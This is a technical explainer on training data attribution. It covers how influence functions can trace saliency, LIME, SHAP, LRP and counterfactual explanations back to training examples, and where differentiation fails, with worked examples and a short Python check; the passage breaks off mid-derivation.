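# Tracing an explanation of a model's prediction back to its training examples when the explanation is not differentiable

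## Two kinds of explanation and the obstacles to joining them

Interpretability research studies why a trained machine learning model produces the outputs it does. Some methods identify the pixels or words in the input that a prediction depended on, and others identify the training examples that shaped the prediction. A smaller body of work combines the two to find which training examples caused the model to rely on those parts of the input. This calculation is fairly routine when the explanation is a number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, but many explanations don't change smoothly. A list of the three most important words, for instance, stays the same under small changes to the parameters and then changes all at once.

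*Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the question with a film review. When a sentiment classifier was given the test sentence "i loved it!", its output depended most on the word "loved". A user may want to know which training sentences made that word count for so much. The training set, a standard collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels, contains plain endorsements such as "i loved this film", but also a sentence about "an ideal love story", where "love" is part of the name of a genre. The classifier has learned something sound if the weight on "loved" came from the endorsements, but if the weight came partly from love stories, the classifier has mixed up two senses of the word and will presumably misjudge other reviews.

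### What each kind of explanation leaves out

A test-side explanation describes what a trained model relied on for a given test input. It may be a heat map over an image, a list of salient words, or an internal feature of the network that was active for that input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups methods for scoring input features by technique. Some mask part of the input and record how the output changes, while others take the gradient of the output with respect to each feature. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input and uses that model's coefficients as importance scores. The paper treats scores for neurons, layers and other internal parts as a separate family, but all of these methods study a trained model with fixed parameters.

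Training data attribution estimates how much each training example changed some property of the trained model. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines it generally as a function that takes an example of interest and a training set, and returns a real number for each training example that represents its importance to the model's output.

Each kind of explanation leaves out what the other covers. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give the example of a heat map that can highlight a zebra's stripes without indicating whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from some unrelated pattern in the training set. Training data attribution can flag a training image without indicating which region of it mattered. Meng and colleagues argue that test-side methods do not explain why the model focuses on the part they identify, and that training-side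 methods do not explain how the examples they identify affect the prediction.

The gap matters most when someone wants to repair a model. Bacha and George also mention a familiar failure, in which most training pictures of cows show grass and the model mistakes a cow in a desert for a camel. A heat map of the desert photograph might show that the model relied on the sand. This partly diagnoses the error but doesn't show what to change in the training set, which requires finding the training images that led the model to rely on sand.

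### The two obstacles

Meng and colleagues give two reasons why the joint question is hard. Test-side methods are usually not differentiable with respect to the training examples, and measuring a training example's influence can take a long time because it requires retraining the model.

Leave-one-out retraining means training the model again without one example and comparing the results. The comparison uses a measurement φ(θ), a single number computed from the model's parameters θ, whose dependence on the training data we want to trace. If θ* are the original parameters and θ₋z are the parameters after training without example z, the effect of removing z is φ(θ₋z) − φ(θ*).

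This definition is hard to improve on and works for any kind of model, but applying it takes a lot of computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, count n + 1 trained models for a training set of n examples: one trained on all the data and one for each omitted example. One dataset that Meng and colleagues used, a set of IMDB film reviews, has 25,000 training examples, so a complete set of leave-one-out results would take 25,001 training runs. That number is enough only if training on the same data always produces the same model. Modern training uses random starting points and random data order, so the difference between two runs mixes the effect of the missing example with ordinary variation between runs. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise slowly, since halving the error takes about four times as many models.

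Leave-one-out retraining works for any φ, though. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of removing a set of examples in the same way, and suggests the sign of a regression coefficient as one possible measurement. The sign has no useful derivative, because it is constant except for a jump at zero, but we can still retrain the model and check whether the sign changed.

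The two obstacles are linked because the standard way to avoid retraining, the influence function, uses a derivative in place of the retrained model. With unlimited computing power, we could retrain the model, and it would not matter whether an explanation had a derivative.

### Deriving the influence function

An influence function is the derivative of a trained model's parameters, or of a quantity computed from them, with respect to the weight of one training example. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning. Koh and Liang's derivation takes only a few lines of calculus, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) writes it out for a general φ.

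Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ. Training finds the θ* that minimises the average loss over the n training examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z an extra weight ε, and let θ*(ε) be the parameters that minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original problem, so θ*(0) = θ*. Every example already carries a weight of 1/n inside R. Setting ε = −1/n therefore cancels z's term exactly, and θ*(−1/n) is the model that leave-one-out retraining would produce. The remaining sum still has n in its denominator where n − 1 might look more natural, but a constant factor does not move a minimum. (Readers who consult Meng and colleagues will find the removal weight written as −1 at one point. That would suit a summed loss. Their loss is an average, and the approximation they give a few lines later has the correct factor of 1/n.)

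At a minimum the gradient is zero. This holds for every small ε, which gives an equation that one can differentiate:

∇R(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating the first term with respect to ε gives the second derivatives of R multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. The product rule turns the second term into ∇L plus a piece that still contains ε and so vanishes at ε = 0. What remains is

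H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss R with respect to the parameters, at θ*. Solving for the rate of change gives the influence of z on the parameters:

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The chain rule carries this over to any measurement that is a differentiable function of the parameters:

dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Removing z means moving ε from 0 to −1/n. If φ changed at a constant rate along the way, the effect of removal would be this derivative times −1/n, and that is the approximation people use:

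φ(θ₋z) − φ(θ*) ≈ (1/n) ∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) depends on the training example z. If the model fits z perfectly, the gradient is zero and so is the influence. The matrix H⁻¹ depends on the whole training set. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other examples to the removal of z. Where the training loss is nearly flat, a small push moves the parameters far. The explanation affects the influence only through ∇φ(θ*).

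Researchers mostly set φ to the loss on a test example, which makes the formula a tool for explaining predictions, but the derivation allows other choices. Meng and colleagues set φ to a saliency score, the gradient of the model's output with respect to an input feature, to trace the explanation rather than the prediction back to the training examples. The formula does require φ to change with the parameters θ. Bacha and George recall an earlier finding that some saliency methods produce similar maps even after the network's parameters are randomised. Little of such an explanation can be traced to the training data, which can affect it only through θ.

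### What the derivation assumes

The derivation treats the parameters after reweighting as uniquely determined, so it assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum and that training reached it. It also requires the loss to be twice differentiable and its Hessian to be invertible. Koh and Liang meet these conditions by assuming that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, with a positive definite Hessian at the minimum. The last step assumes that φ has a derivative at θ*.

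The derivative can be defined under a weaker condition than convexity. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) starts from any interior stationary point, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, provided that the Hessian there is invertible. The implicit function theorem then guarantees a single smooth path of solutions close to θ*. The derivative describes only how that local solution shifts, and a new training run from a different starting point may reach a different solution.

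Neural networks usually fail the weaker condition too. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the loss surfaces of these networks often have flat or downward-curving directions, and that practitioners rarely train the networks to convergence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a paper on random variation in training, calls the assumptions unrealistic for deep learning and says it is perhaps surprising that the method works as well as it does there. Only retraining can show how well it works.

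The assumption that φ is differentiable has attracted less attention, probably because φ is usually a loss, and a loss smooth enough for training by gradient descent is generally smooth enough to serve as φ. A list of top words is not differentiable, and a convex training problem would not change that. The differentiability obstacle is therefore that the formula can lack a usable ∇φ even when dθ*/dε is well defined.

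### A four-point example

A model small enough to solve by hand illustrates all of these quantities. Its output is f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)². In terms of the film review, x₁ and x₂ can represent the presence of two words, and y a sentiment score. Training examples A and B contain only the first word, so x = (1, 0), and their targets are 1.3 and 0.9. The other two examples, C and D, contain only the second word, so x = (0, 1), and both have the target 1.05.

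Only A and B affect θ₁, and its best fit is the mean of their targets, 1.10. C and D both give θ₂ = 1.05, so the trained parameters are θ* = (1.10, 1.05). Because the model is linear, each feature's saliency score equals its parameter on every test input. The model relies on both words, but slightly more on the first.

Suppose a user asks what A contributed to the saliency score of the first word. The measurement is φ(θ) = θ₁, with gradient (1, 0). The model predicts 1.10 for A where the target is 1.3, so the loss gradient is (−0.20, 0). Each parameter appears in two of the four examples, which gives the averaged loss a second derivative of ½ in each direction. H⁻¹ thus multiplies the gradient by 2. The influence of A on θ₁ is −2 × (−0.20) = 0.40 per unit of weight. Removing A changes its weight by −¼, so the influence function predicts that θ₁ will fall by 0.10, from 1.10 to 1.00.

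Retraining gives a different number. Without A, only B has anything to do with θ₁, and the fit moves all the way to B's target of 0.90. The true fall is 0.20, twice the prediction. The same calculation for the other examples gives these results:

| Example removed | Loss gradient at the fit | θ predicted by the influence function | θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.20, 0) | (1.00, 1.05) | (0.90, 1.05) |
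| B | (0.20, 0) | (1.20, 1.05) | (1.30, 1.05) |
| C | (0, 0) | (1.10, 1.05) | (1.10, 1.05) |
| D | (0, 0) | (1.10, 1.05) | (1.10, 1.05) |

In both columns, removing A leaves the first word with a lower saliency score than the second, which reverses their order.

The example also shows why tracing an explanation differs from tracing a prediction. For a test input that contains only the second word, x = (0, 1), the model's output is θ₂ = 1.05. A has no influence on this output, which doesn't depend on θ₁, but it has considerable influence on the first word's saliency score, which is still θ₁. Someone who ran ordinary training data attribution on the prediction would conclude that A was irrelevant. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Kowal and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models. When φ was the loss on test examples, the usual choice, it surfaced training examples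 tied to generic concepts in the query. A φ built on the concept of interest recovered that concept more directly.

### Why the prediction is half the true change

Geertsema and Geertsema offer a way to interpret the predicted value of 1.00. To first order, deleting an example has the same effect as changing its target to the model's own fitted value. Changing A's target from 1.3 to 1.10 brings the mean of A and B to 1.00. A then no longer pulls θ₁ upwards, but it remains in the data and keeps θ₁ close to 1.10, whereas actually deleting A removes both effects.

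Statisticians measure that hold by an example's leverage, h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X is the table of all training inputs. In linear regression, leverage is how much the fitted value at an example changes when that example's target rises by one unit. A and B share θ₁ equally, so raising A's target by one unit raises its fitted value by half a unit, and A's leverage is ½. Hu and colleagues restate the classical result that, in linear regression, the true effect of removing an example equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. For A that is −0.10 / (1 − ½) = −0.20, exactly the change that retraining produced.

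*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) attributes the factor to the Hessian. The influence function uses the curvature of the loss over all the data, whereas exact removal uses the curvature without the removed example. Removing A lowers the second derivative in the θ₁ direction from ½ to ¼, so the same gradient moves θ₁ twice as far. The exact path between the two models is θ₁(ε) = (0.55 + 1.3ε) / (0.5 + ε). Its slope rises from 0.40 at ε = 0 to 1.60 at ε = −¼, but the influence function uses the initial slope throughout.

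The error is this large partly because the dataset is tiny. If a hundred examples shared the input (1, 0), each would have a leverage of 1/100 and the estimate would fall short by only one per cent. The error remains large for rare examples, which are often the interesting ones. If only one example has some feature, its leverage is 1 and the correction divides by zero, because without that example nothing in the data determines the feature's parameter. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) therefore excludes a leverage of 1 from its leave-one-out theorem. In every other case the theorem gives all the leave-one-out coefficients from a single least-squares fit, so linear regression needs no retraining. There is no exact counterpart to this theorem for neural networks.

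In the four-point example all leverages are equal, so every estimate is too small by the same factor and the ranking of the examples is still correct. Unequal leverages can make the ranking wrong too. Hu and colleagues construct a linear regression in which the influence function scores one example highest, but removing a different example, the one with the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most. They prove that such failures occur under fairly simple conditions. These failures concern extreme examples in particular, and the estimates may still correlate well with the true effects across the whole dataset.

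### Scoring a method on many subsets

Researchers commonly measure overall accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. They train models on many random subsets of the training data and compute the rank correlation between the actual and predicted results. The predicted result for a subset is the sum of its members' attribution scores. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) defines the actual result as an expected value over training randomness, estimated by training several times on each subset, and averages the correlations over test examples.

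The definition accepts any real-valued model output, so a saliency score can replace the usual loss. A method gets an LDS of 1 if it ranks all the subsets correctly, even if its predicted changes are the wrong size. Geertsema and Geertsema point out that rank correlations ignore scale, so the LDS would not show that the influence function halves every nonzero change in the table above.

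## Finding where differentiation fails

To trace an explanation with an influence function, we need a derivative along the whole path from a training example to what the user finally reads. The path has three links. The training link runs from the training data to the parameters, the explanation link from the parameters to a set of raw scores, and the reporting link from the raw scores to a reported result, such as a list of top words. Write s(θ) for the raw scores and r(s) for the reported result. With ε again the extra weight on one training example, the chain rule gives

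dr/dε = r′(s) · ∂s/∂θ · dθ*/dε

The product is undefined if any factor is undefined, and a factor of zero can make the product zero. The zero causes more trouble in practice because software returns it without an error message.

Each link has its own test:

- Training link: reduce the weight of one example gradually and check whether the training loss changes smoothly. This presupposes a loss in which a single example has a weight.
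- Explanation link: keep the input and all settings of the explanation method fixed, change the parameters slightly, and check whether the raw scores change in proportion.
- Reporting link: change the raw scores slightly and check whether the reported result changes in proportion, stays the same or jumps.

### Losses that do not split into one term per example

The influence function derivation adds ε L(z, θ) to the average loss, so it requires each training example z to have its own loss term. Some common losses have no such terms. Cox regression, a standard model of the time until an event such as death, compares each patient who died with all the patients whose recorded times are later, so a patient who lived long appears in the terms of many others. Contrastive losses, which teach a network to place related items closer together than unrelated ones, also mix several items in each term.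 A search engine's ranking loss may have a separate term for each query but not for each web page, so we can reweight only whole queries.

Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, write such a loss as L(θ, b), where b is a list of ones and zeros recording which examples are present. An example is either in or out, so there is no derivative with respect to b. Their versatile influence function, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, replaces the gradient of z's own loss with the gradient of a difference:

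VIF(z) = −[(1/n) ∇²L(θ*, all)]⁻¹ ∇[L(θ*, all) − L(θ*, all but z)]

The method evaluates both losses at the original parameters θ*, so it needs no retraining. The full loss has zero gradient at θ*, but the loss without z generally doesn't, and the formula estimates how far the parameters must move to bring that gradient back to zero. As with the ordinary influence function, removing z changes the parameters by about −1/n times the formula's value. If the loss is a sum over examples, every term except z's cancels in the difference between the two losses, and the formula becomes the ordinary influence function. As before, the chain rule gives the influence on a measurement φ.

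Deng and colleagues compared the estimates with leave-one-out retraining. They also correlated two rounds of retraining with different random seeds, which indicates the best result one could expect:

| Task and dataset | Correlation of estimate with retraining | Correlation between two retrainings | Time to retrain | Time to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, METABRIC | 0.997 | 0.997 | 24 min | 2.43 s |
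| Survival, SUPPORT | 0.943 | 0.955 | 225 min | 12.3 s |
| Network embedding, Karate | 0.407 | 0.419 | 204 min | 109 min |
| Ranking, Mediamill | 0.823 | 0.999 | 52 min | 2.6 min |
| Ranking, Delicious | 0.906 | 0.999 | 660 min | 2.8 min |

The survival estimates are about as good as retraining. The network embedding depends on random walks, so even two retrainings agree poorly. On the ranking tasks, the estimates are good but clearly worse than retraining, although Deng and colleagues say the method matches retraining in every setting. The models were small, with at most two layers, and the formal derivation assumes a convex loss. The method repairs the training link for these losses, but it has the same difficulties with large neural networks as the ordinary influence function.

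### Explanations computed by a backward pass

The simplest explanation of this kind is the saliency score, ∂f/∂xᵢ. Its derivative with respect to the parameters is a mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂θ∂xᵢ, which we can compute by running automatic differentiation twice. It exists wherever the network is smooth. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) and have a kink at z = 0, but a unit's input is seldom exactly zero. Some versions report the absolute value of the gradient, which adds another kink where the gradient changes sign.

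Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x̄, often all zeros, to the actual input x:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at x and at x̄. An average of differentiable gradients is differentiable, so this method passes the test too.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its input. The common version, ε-LRP, adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid division by zero (this ε is unrelated to the weight of a training example). DeepLIFT is similar but distributes the difference between the outputs at x and at a baseline.

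Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that ε-LRP and the Rescale version of DeepLIFT both amount to ordinary backpropagation with one substitution. Write σ for a unit's activation function and z for its input. Backpropagation multiplies by the slope σ′(z) at each unit. ε-LRP uses the ratio σ(z)/z instead, and DeepLIFT uses [σ(z) − σ(z̄)]/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the unit's input at the baseline. The final step multiplies the result by x for ε-LRP and by x − x̄ for DeepLIFT. For a ReLU, σ(z)/z equals 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, the same as the slope, so in a ReLU network ε-LRP is the gradient times the input. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same result by a different method. In these networks, ε-LRP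 is therefore differentiable in θ wherever the gradient is.

*ViG-Bias* (2024) describes how Grad-CAM produces a heat map for an image network. The method takes the gradient of a class score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, then averages each map's gradient over the image to get a weight for that map. The weighted maps form a heat map, which is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The result is differentiable except at a few kinks added by the scaling, for example where a different pixel becomes the brightest.

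Training practice confirms this. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) gives the general form of an objective that penalises a model's explanations as the ordinary task loss plus λ times a penalty on the difference between the explanation and a human's view of what matters. Minimising such a penalty by gradient descent requires ∂s/∂θ, as the explanation link does. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, used ordinary backpropagation to optimise objectives that contained LRP and Grad-CAM maps. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) optimises LRP heat maps during training so that a classifier relies less on image backgrounds. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) cites a distillation method that aligns the Grad-CAM maps of a small student network and the larger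 teacher it learns from. For text, *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) adds a penalty on integrated gradients to the usual classification loss.

A derivative can exist and still carry little information, as with the saliency maps mentioned earlier that change little when the model's parameters are randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the maps from many modified-backpropagation methods, including forms of LRP, do not depend on the parameters of later layers. DeepLIFT was the exception. For the other maps, ∂s/∂θ is close to zero for the parameters of those layers.

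### Explanations computed from the model's outputs

LIME and SHAP never use the network's gradients. They run the model on many altered copies of the input and summarise the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME with copies that lack random parts of the input, and they weighted each copy by its similarity to the original when fitting the linear model. The fit is a weighted least-squares problem, and *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) writes out the equation that its solution satisfies. Solved for the coefficients β, it is

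β = (ZᵀΠZ)⁻¹ ZᵀΠ f(θ)

Each row of Z shows which parts one copy keeps, Π is a diagonal matrix of similarity weights, and f(θ) lists the model's outputs on the copies. If we hold the copies fixed, only f(θ) depends on the parameters. Each LIME coefficient is then a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs, so it is differentiable whenever those outputs are.

The same holds for SHAP, which scores a feature by its average effect on the output when added to different subsets of the other features. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write SHAP, LIME and simple occlusion in the form s = Av, where v lists the model's outputs for all subsets of features and A is a fixed matrix. They prove that if none of the model's outputs changes by more than δ, the vector of SHAP scores for d features moves by at most 2√d · δ. SHAP's raw scores therefore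 cannot jump while the model changes smoothly.

In the four-point example, with test input (1, 1) and zero representing a missing word, LIME and SHAP both give 1.10 for the first word and 1.05 for the second, the same as the saliency scores. A's influence on the first word's score is again 0.40 per unit of weight.

In LIME, differentiation breaks down in the steps around the fit. The usual procedure draws new random copies on each run, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues also select K features before the final fit, and the selected set can change abruptly. They allow f to be either a class probability or a yes-or-no label, and the label's derivative is zero almost everywhere.

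LIME has a further problem with numerical tabular data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default software, which divides each feature into four bins at the quantiles of the training data and takes the means and variances for its random sampling from the same data. Removing a training example can therefore change the explanation even if the model stays the same. An influence function misses this effect because it tracks only changes that pass through θ. An input that crosses a bin boundary may also receive a completely different explanation. SHAP, too, depends directly on the training data when its user fills in missing features with values from the training set.

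### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that would have led to a different prediction. For a rejected loan applicant, it might be the same application with less debt. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, describe the usual objective for a candidate input x′:

G(x, x′) = λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pulls the model's output towards the desired class, and the second keeps x′ close to the original x. If the search ends at a minimum where G is smooth and its matrix of second derivatives in x′ is invertible, the counterfactual has a derivative with respect to θ. This derivative comes from implicit differentiation, the same method that produces the influence function. *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (2016) sets out the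 method for minimisers in general.

Searches in practice often don't meet these conditions. The objective can have several local minima, and Slack and colleagues show that searches from nearby starting points can end in different ones. A small change in the parameters could presumably have the same effect. In *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026), the search takes up to T steps of gradient descent and accepts a counterfactual once the probability of the target class reaches a set threshold. The accepted point need not be a minimum, and the number of steps needed to reach it can change abruptly with θ. A common choice of d divides each feature's change by that feature's typical spread in the dataset, which gives the training data another way to affect the counterfactual besides through θ.

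### Testing the claim about LRP, LIME and DeepLIFT

Meng and colleagues rejected these three methods because "they are not differentiable with respect to training examples" and chose the saliency score because it is differentiable. The claim is wrong for LRP and DeepLIFT, except at isolated points where the saliency score may not be differentiable either. For LIME, the claim is wrong if the copies and the selected features stay fixed, but it is fair for LIME's usual output, because LIME normally draws new samples and selects features each time it runs.

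Their own method also includes a discrete step, ranking the words of the test sentence by saliency score to find the one on which the model relied most. They then keep that word fixed and trace its score, so they never have to differentiate the ranking. The same precaution would have worked for LIME. The saliency score may still have been the most convenient choice, since any deep learning library computes it without special rules. Code that produces LRP or DeepLIFT maps by overriding the library's gradient rules needs care, because differentiating a second time may apply the override where the true derivative is needed.

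### The zero derivative of a top-ranked feature

Differentiation fails at the reporting link when the explanation is reported as a ranking or top-k list. In the four-point example, the scores are 1.10 and 1.05, so the first word ranks first. Let r be 1 if the first word is on top and 0 otherwise. A slight change in A's weight moves θ₁ slightly, but r stays at 1. The derivative of r with respect to A's weight is therefore zero, and an influence function predicts that removing A will have no effect on r. In the earlier retraining results, however, removing A puts the second word on top.

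The derivative is correct for very small changes. On the exact path of θ₁ given earlier, the words swap places at ε = −0.10, after A has lost 40 per cent of its weight, and a derivative at ε = 0 contains no information about a jump that far away. The derivative is also zero for B, C and D, whose removal leaves the first word on top. A method that differentiates the top word would give all four examples the same score and could not identify A as the one that matters.

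Differentiation fails in the same way with thresholds. A heat map reduced to "important" and "unimportant" pixels has a zero derivative until some pixel crosses the threshold. The derivative doesn't exist exactly at a tie or on a threshold.

### The same failure inside a ReLU network

A zero derivative can also arise in the explanation link, even when the user reports the raw saliency score. For example, suppose a single unit f(x) = relu(w·x + b) has x = 1, w = 1 and b = −0.9. The ReLU's input is 0.1, so the unit is active and its saliency score is w = 1. While the unit stays active, this score doesn't depend on b, so its derivative with respect to b is 0. But lowering b by 0.15 makes the ReLU's input −0.05, which switches the unit off and reduces the saliency score from 1 to 0.

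The saliency score is the slope of the ReLU times w, and the slope is a step function. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the second derivative of a ReLU is ill-defined at zero and can be represented there by an infinitely narrow spike. Automatic differentiation omits the spike but still captures the score's direct dependence on w, with a derivative of 1 here. In a large network, the saliency score therefore still responds to training examples through the weights, but the derivative leaves out every effect of units switching on or off. The Hessian in the training link leaves out these effects too.

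Softplus is a smooth replacement for the ReLU:

σ(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

With β = 10, the unit's saliency score is 0.73, and the derivative of that score with respect to b is 1.97. If b decreases by 0.15, the derivative predicts a change of −0.29 in the score, and the true change is −0.35. The estimate is now reasonable, though it describes a slightly different unit, whose saliency score starts at 0.73.

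A larger β makes softplus more like a ReLU and brings the problem back. At β = 100, the predicted change is negative but smaller than 0.001 in magnitude, while the true change is −0.99. Therefore, β should be small enough that the smooth region covers the changes that removing an example causes. One can train the network with softplus from the start or substitute it only when computing the explanation, as in earlier work that Dombrowski and colleagues mention. However, Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP fails to produce meaningful scores with softplus, probably because σ(z)/z can become extremely large near zero.

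Explanations that compare outputs avoid much of the problem. With a baseline of x̄ = 0, DeepLIFT and SHAP both give this ReLU unit a score of f(1) − f(0) = 0.10. The derivative of that score with respect to b is 1, so the predicted change is −0.15, while the true change is −0.10. Meng and colleagues preferred the saliency score to DeepLIFT, but DeepLIFT is easier to trace on this unit. The exact integrated gradient is also 0.10, with a derivative of 1. But software usually approximates the integral with a sum of gradients at separate points. Each of those gradients has a zero derivative with respect to b, so automatic differentiation of the sum returns 0.

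### A finite-difference check

A simple way to find these failures is to compare the derivative with the change that results from actually moving the parameters. For a measurement φ, a direction v in parameter space and a step size t, compute

[φ(θ + tv) − φ(θ − tv)] / 2t

and compare it with ∇φᵀv from automatic differentiation. This Python code runs the check on the examples above:

```python
import math

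def check(phi, p):
    return [round((phi(p + t) - phi(p - t)) / (2 * t), 2)
            for t in (0.01, 0.15)]

score    = lambda th1: th1                 # saliency score of word 1
top      = lambda th1: float(th1 > 1.05)   # 1 if word 1 ranks first
relu     = lambda b: float(1 + b > 0)      # input gradient with ReLU
softplus = lambda b: 1 / (1 + math.exp(-10 * (1 + b)))

print(check(score, 1.10), check(top, 1.10))
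print(check(relu, -0.9), check(softplus, -0.9))
```

| Measurement | Derivative | Finite difference, t = 0.01 | Finite difference, t = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score of the first word | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the first word ranks first | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Input gradient with ReLU | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Input gradient with softplus, β = 10 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.82 |

With the small step alone, all four measurements would have passed the check. The larger step exposes the two step functions, so the check should include a step about as large as the parameter change from removing an example. For a real network, H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*) is a suitable direction because it is the predicted direction of that change, and t = 1/n gives the predicted size. If H⁻¹ takes too much compute, the plain gradient ∇L(z, θ*) is a rougher substitute.

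The first test is to run the explanation twice on the same model, before changing any parameters. If the two results differ, the method is drawing new random samples each time, and dividing that noise by a small step size t will hide the effect of the parameter change. If the finite difference keeps growing as t shrinks, even with the random seed fixed, the explanation changes abruptly at the model's current parameters. If the finite differences are stable but automatic differentiation returns zero, the code has probably cut the explanation off from the parameters, for example by converting it to a plain array. These tests cover the explanation and reporting links, but testing the training link requires retraining.

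Each kind of break has a corresponding remedy:

- If the training loss has no separate term for each example, use the versatile influence function.
- If ReLU units switch on or off, use softplus with a moderate β, or choose an explanation that compares outputs.
- For a ranking or top-k list, pick the feature first and trace its raw score, or trace the gap between its score and its rival's.
- For a threshold, trace the score or probability before the threshold applies.
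- For fresh random sampling, fix the seed and reuse the same altered copies for every model.
- For a search, run it to a minimum and use implicit differentiation. If it stops early or switches between minima, recompute the explanation after changing the parameters.
- If the explanation method itself uses the training data, freeze its bins and reference values to isolate the effect through the model. To include the direct effect, recompute them without the example.

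## Tracing a gradient-based explanation to training examples and their parts

An influence function can trace a gradient-based explanation directly, because the explanation is a number with a usable derivative. Meng and colleagues developed a method for text classifiers that finds the training sentences that did most to raise the saliency score of one word in a test sentence, and then the words in those sentences that contributed most to that increase.

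### From a salient word to training sentences

A neural text classifier represents each word t of its input by a word vector eₜ, a list of d numbers. Let S be the probability that the classifier assigns to a label. The procedure is:

1. Compute the gradient of S with respect to each word vector, gₜ = ∂S/∂eₜ. Each gradient is also a list of d numbers.
2. Add up the components of each gradient to get one saliency score per word, sₜ = Σⱼ gₜⱼ.
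3. Pick the word with the highest score and keep that word fixed from here on. Call its score s.
4. Differentiate s with respect to the parameters, which gives ∇s(θ*).
5. Multiply the result by the inverse Hessian, v = H⁻¹∇s(θ*).
6. For each training example z, compute the influence −vᵀ∇L(z, θ*), and sort the examples by it.

This is the influence function derived earlier, with φ = s, so a positive influence means that giving z more weight raises the word's saliency score.

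### The mixed second derivative

Step 4 computes the mixed second derivative introduced earlier, summed over the components of the word vector. For a single parameter θₚ,

∂s/∂θₚ = Σⱼ ∂²S/∂θₚ∂eⱼ

where eⱼ is the j-th component of the chosen word's vector. The derivative measures how much a small change in the parameter would alter the output's sensitivity to the word. In the four-point example, the saliency score of the first word is θ₁ itself, so the mixed derivative is 1 for θ₁ and 0 for θ₂. If training also adjusts the word vectors, as it usually does, they belong to θ too.

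In a ReLU network, this derivative would leave out the effect of units switching on and off. That matters less for the BERT and TreeLSTM models that Meng and colleagues used, because these normally have smooth activation functions.

The step that takes the most computation is multiplying the inverse Hessian by a gradient, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product. A single summed score requires one such product, and the resulting vector v can be reused for every training example. But Meng and colleagues write their influence formula for the whole gradient gₜ, which has d components. Each component has its own derivative with respect to θ, so the full version requires d products. For a standard BERT model, whose word vectors have 768 numbers, d is 768.

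If we only need the influence on the sum of the gradient's components, we can add them up before differentiating. The influence formula is linear in ∇φ, so the result equals the sum of the d separate influences. Summing first also saves a lot of memory, because automatic differentiation then doesn't have to build the full matrix of mixed derivatives. For a standard BERT model, which has about 110 million parameters, that matrix would have some 84 billion entries for a single word.

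### Why the choice of output matters

Meng and colleagues differentiate a probability. A classifier computes this from a raw score, or logit, and the conversion has a side effect that the four-point example can illustrate. Suppose a sigmoid function turns the model's output f into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). For a test input that contains both words, f is 2.15 and p is 0.90. The saliency score of the first word is now

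p(1 − p)θ₁ = 0.103

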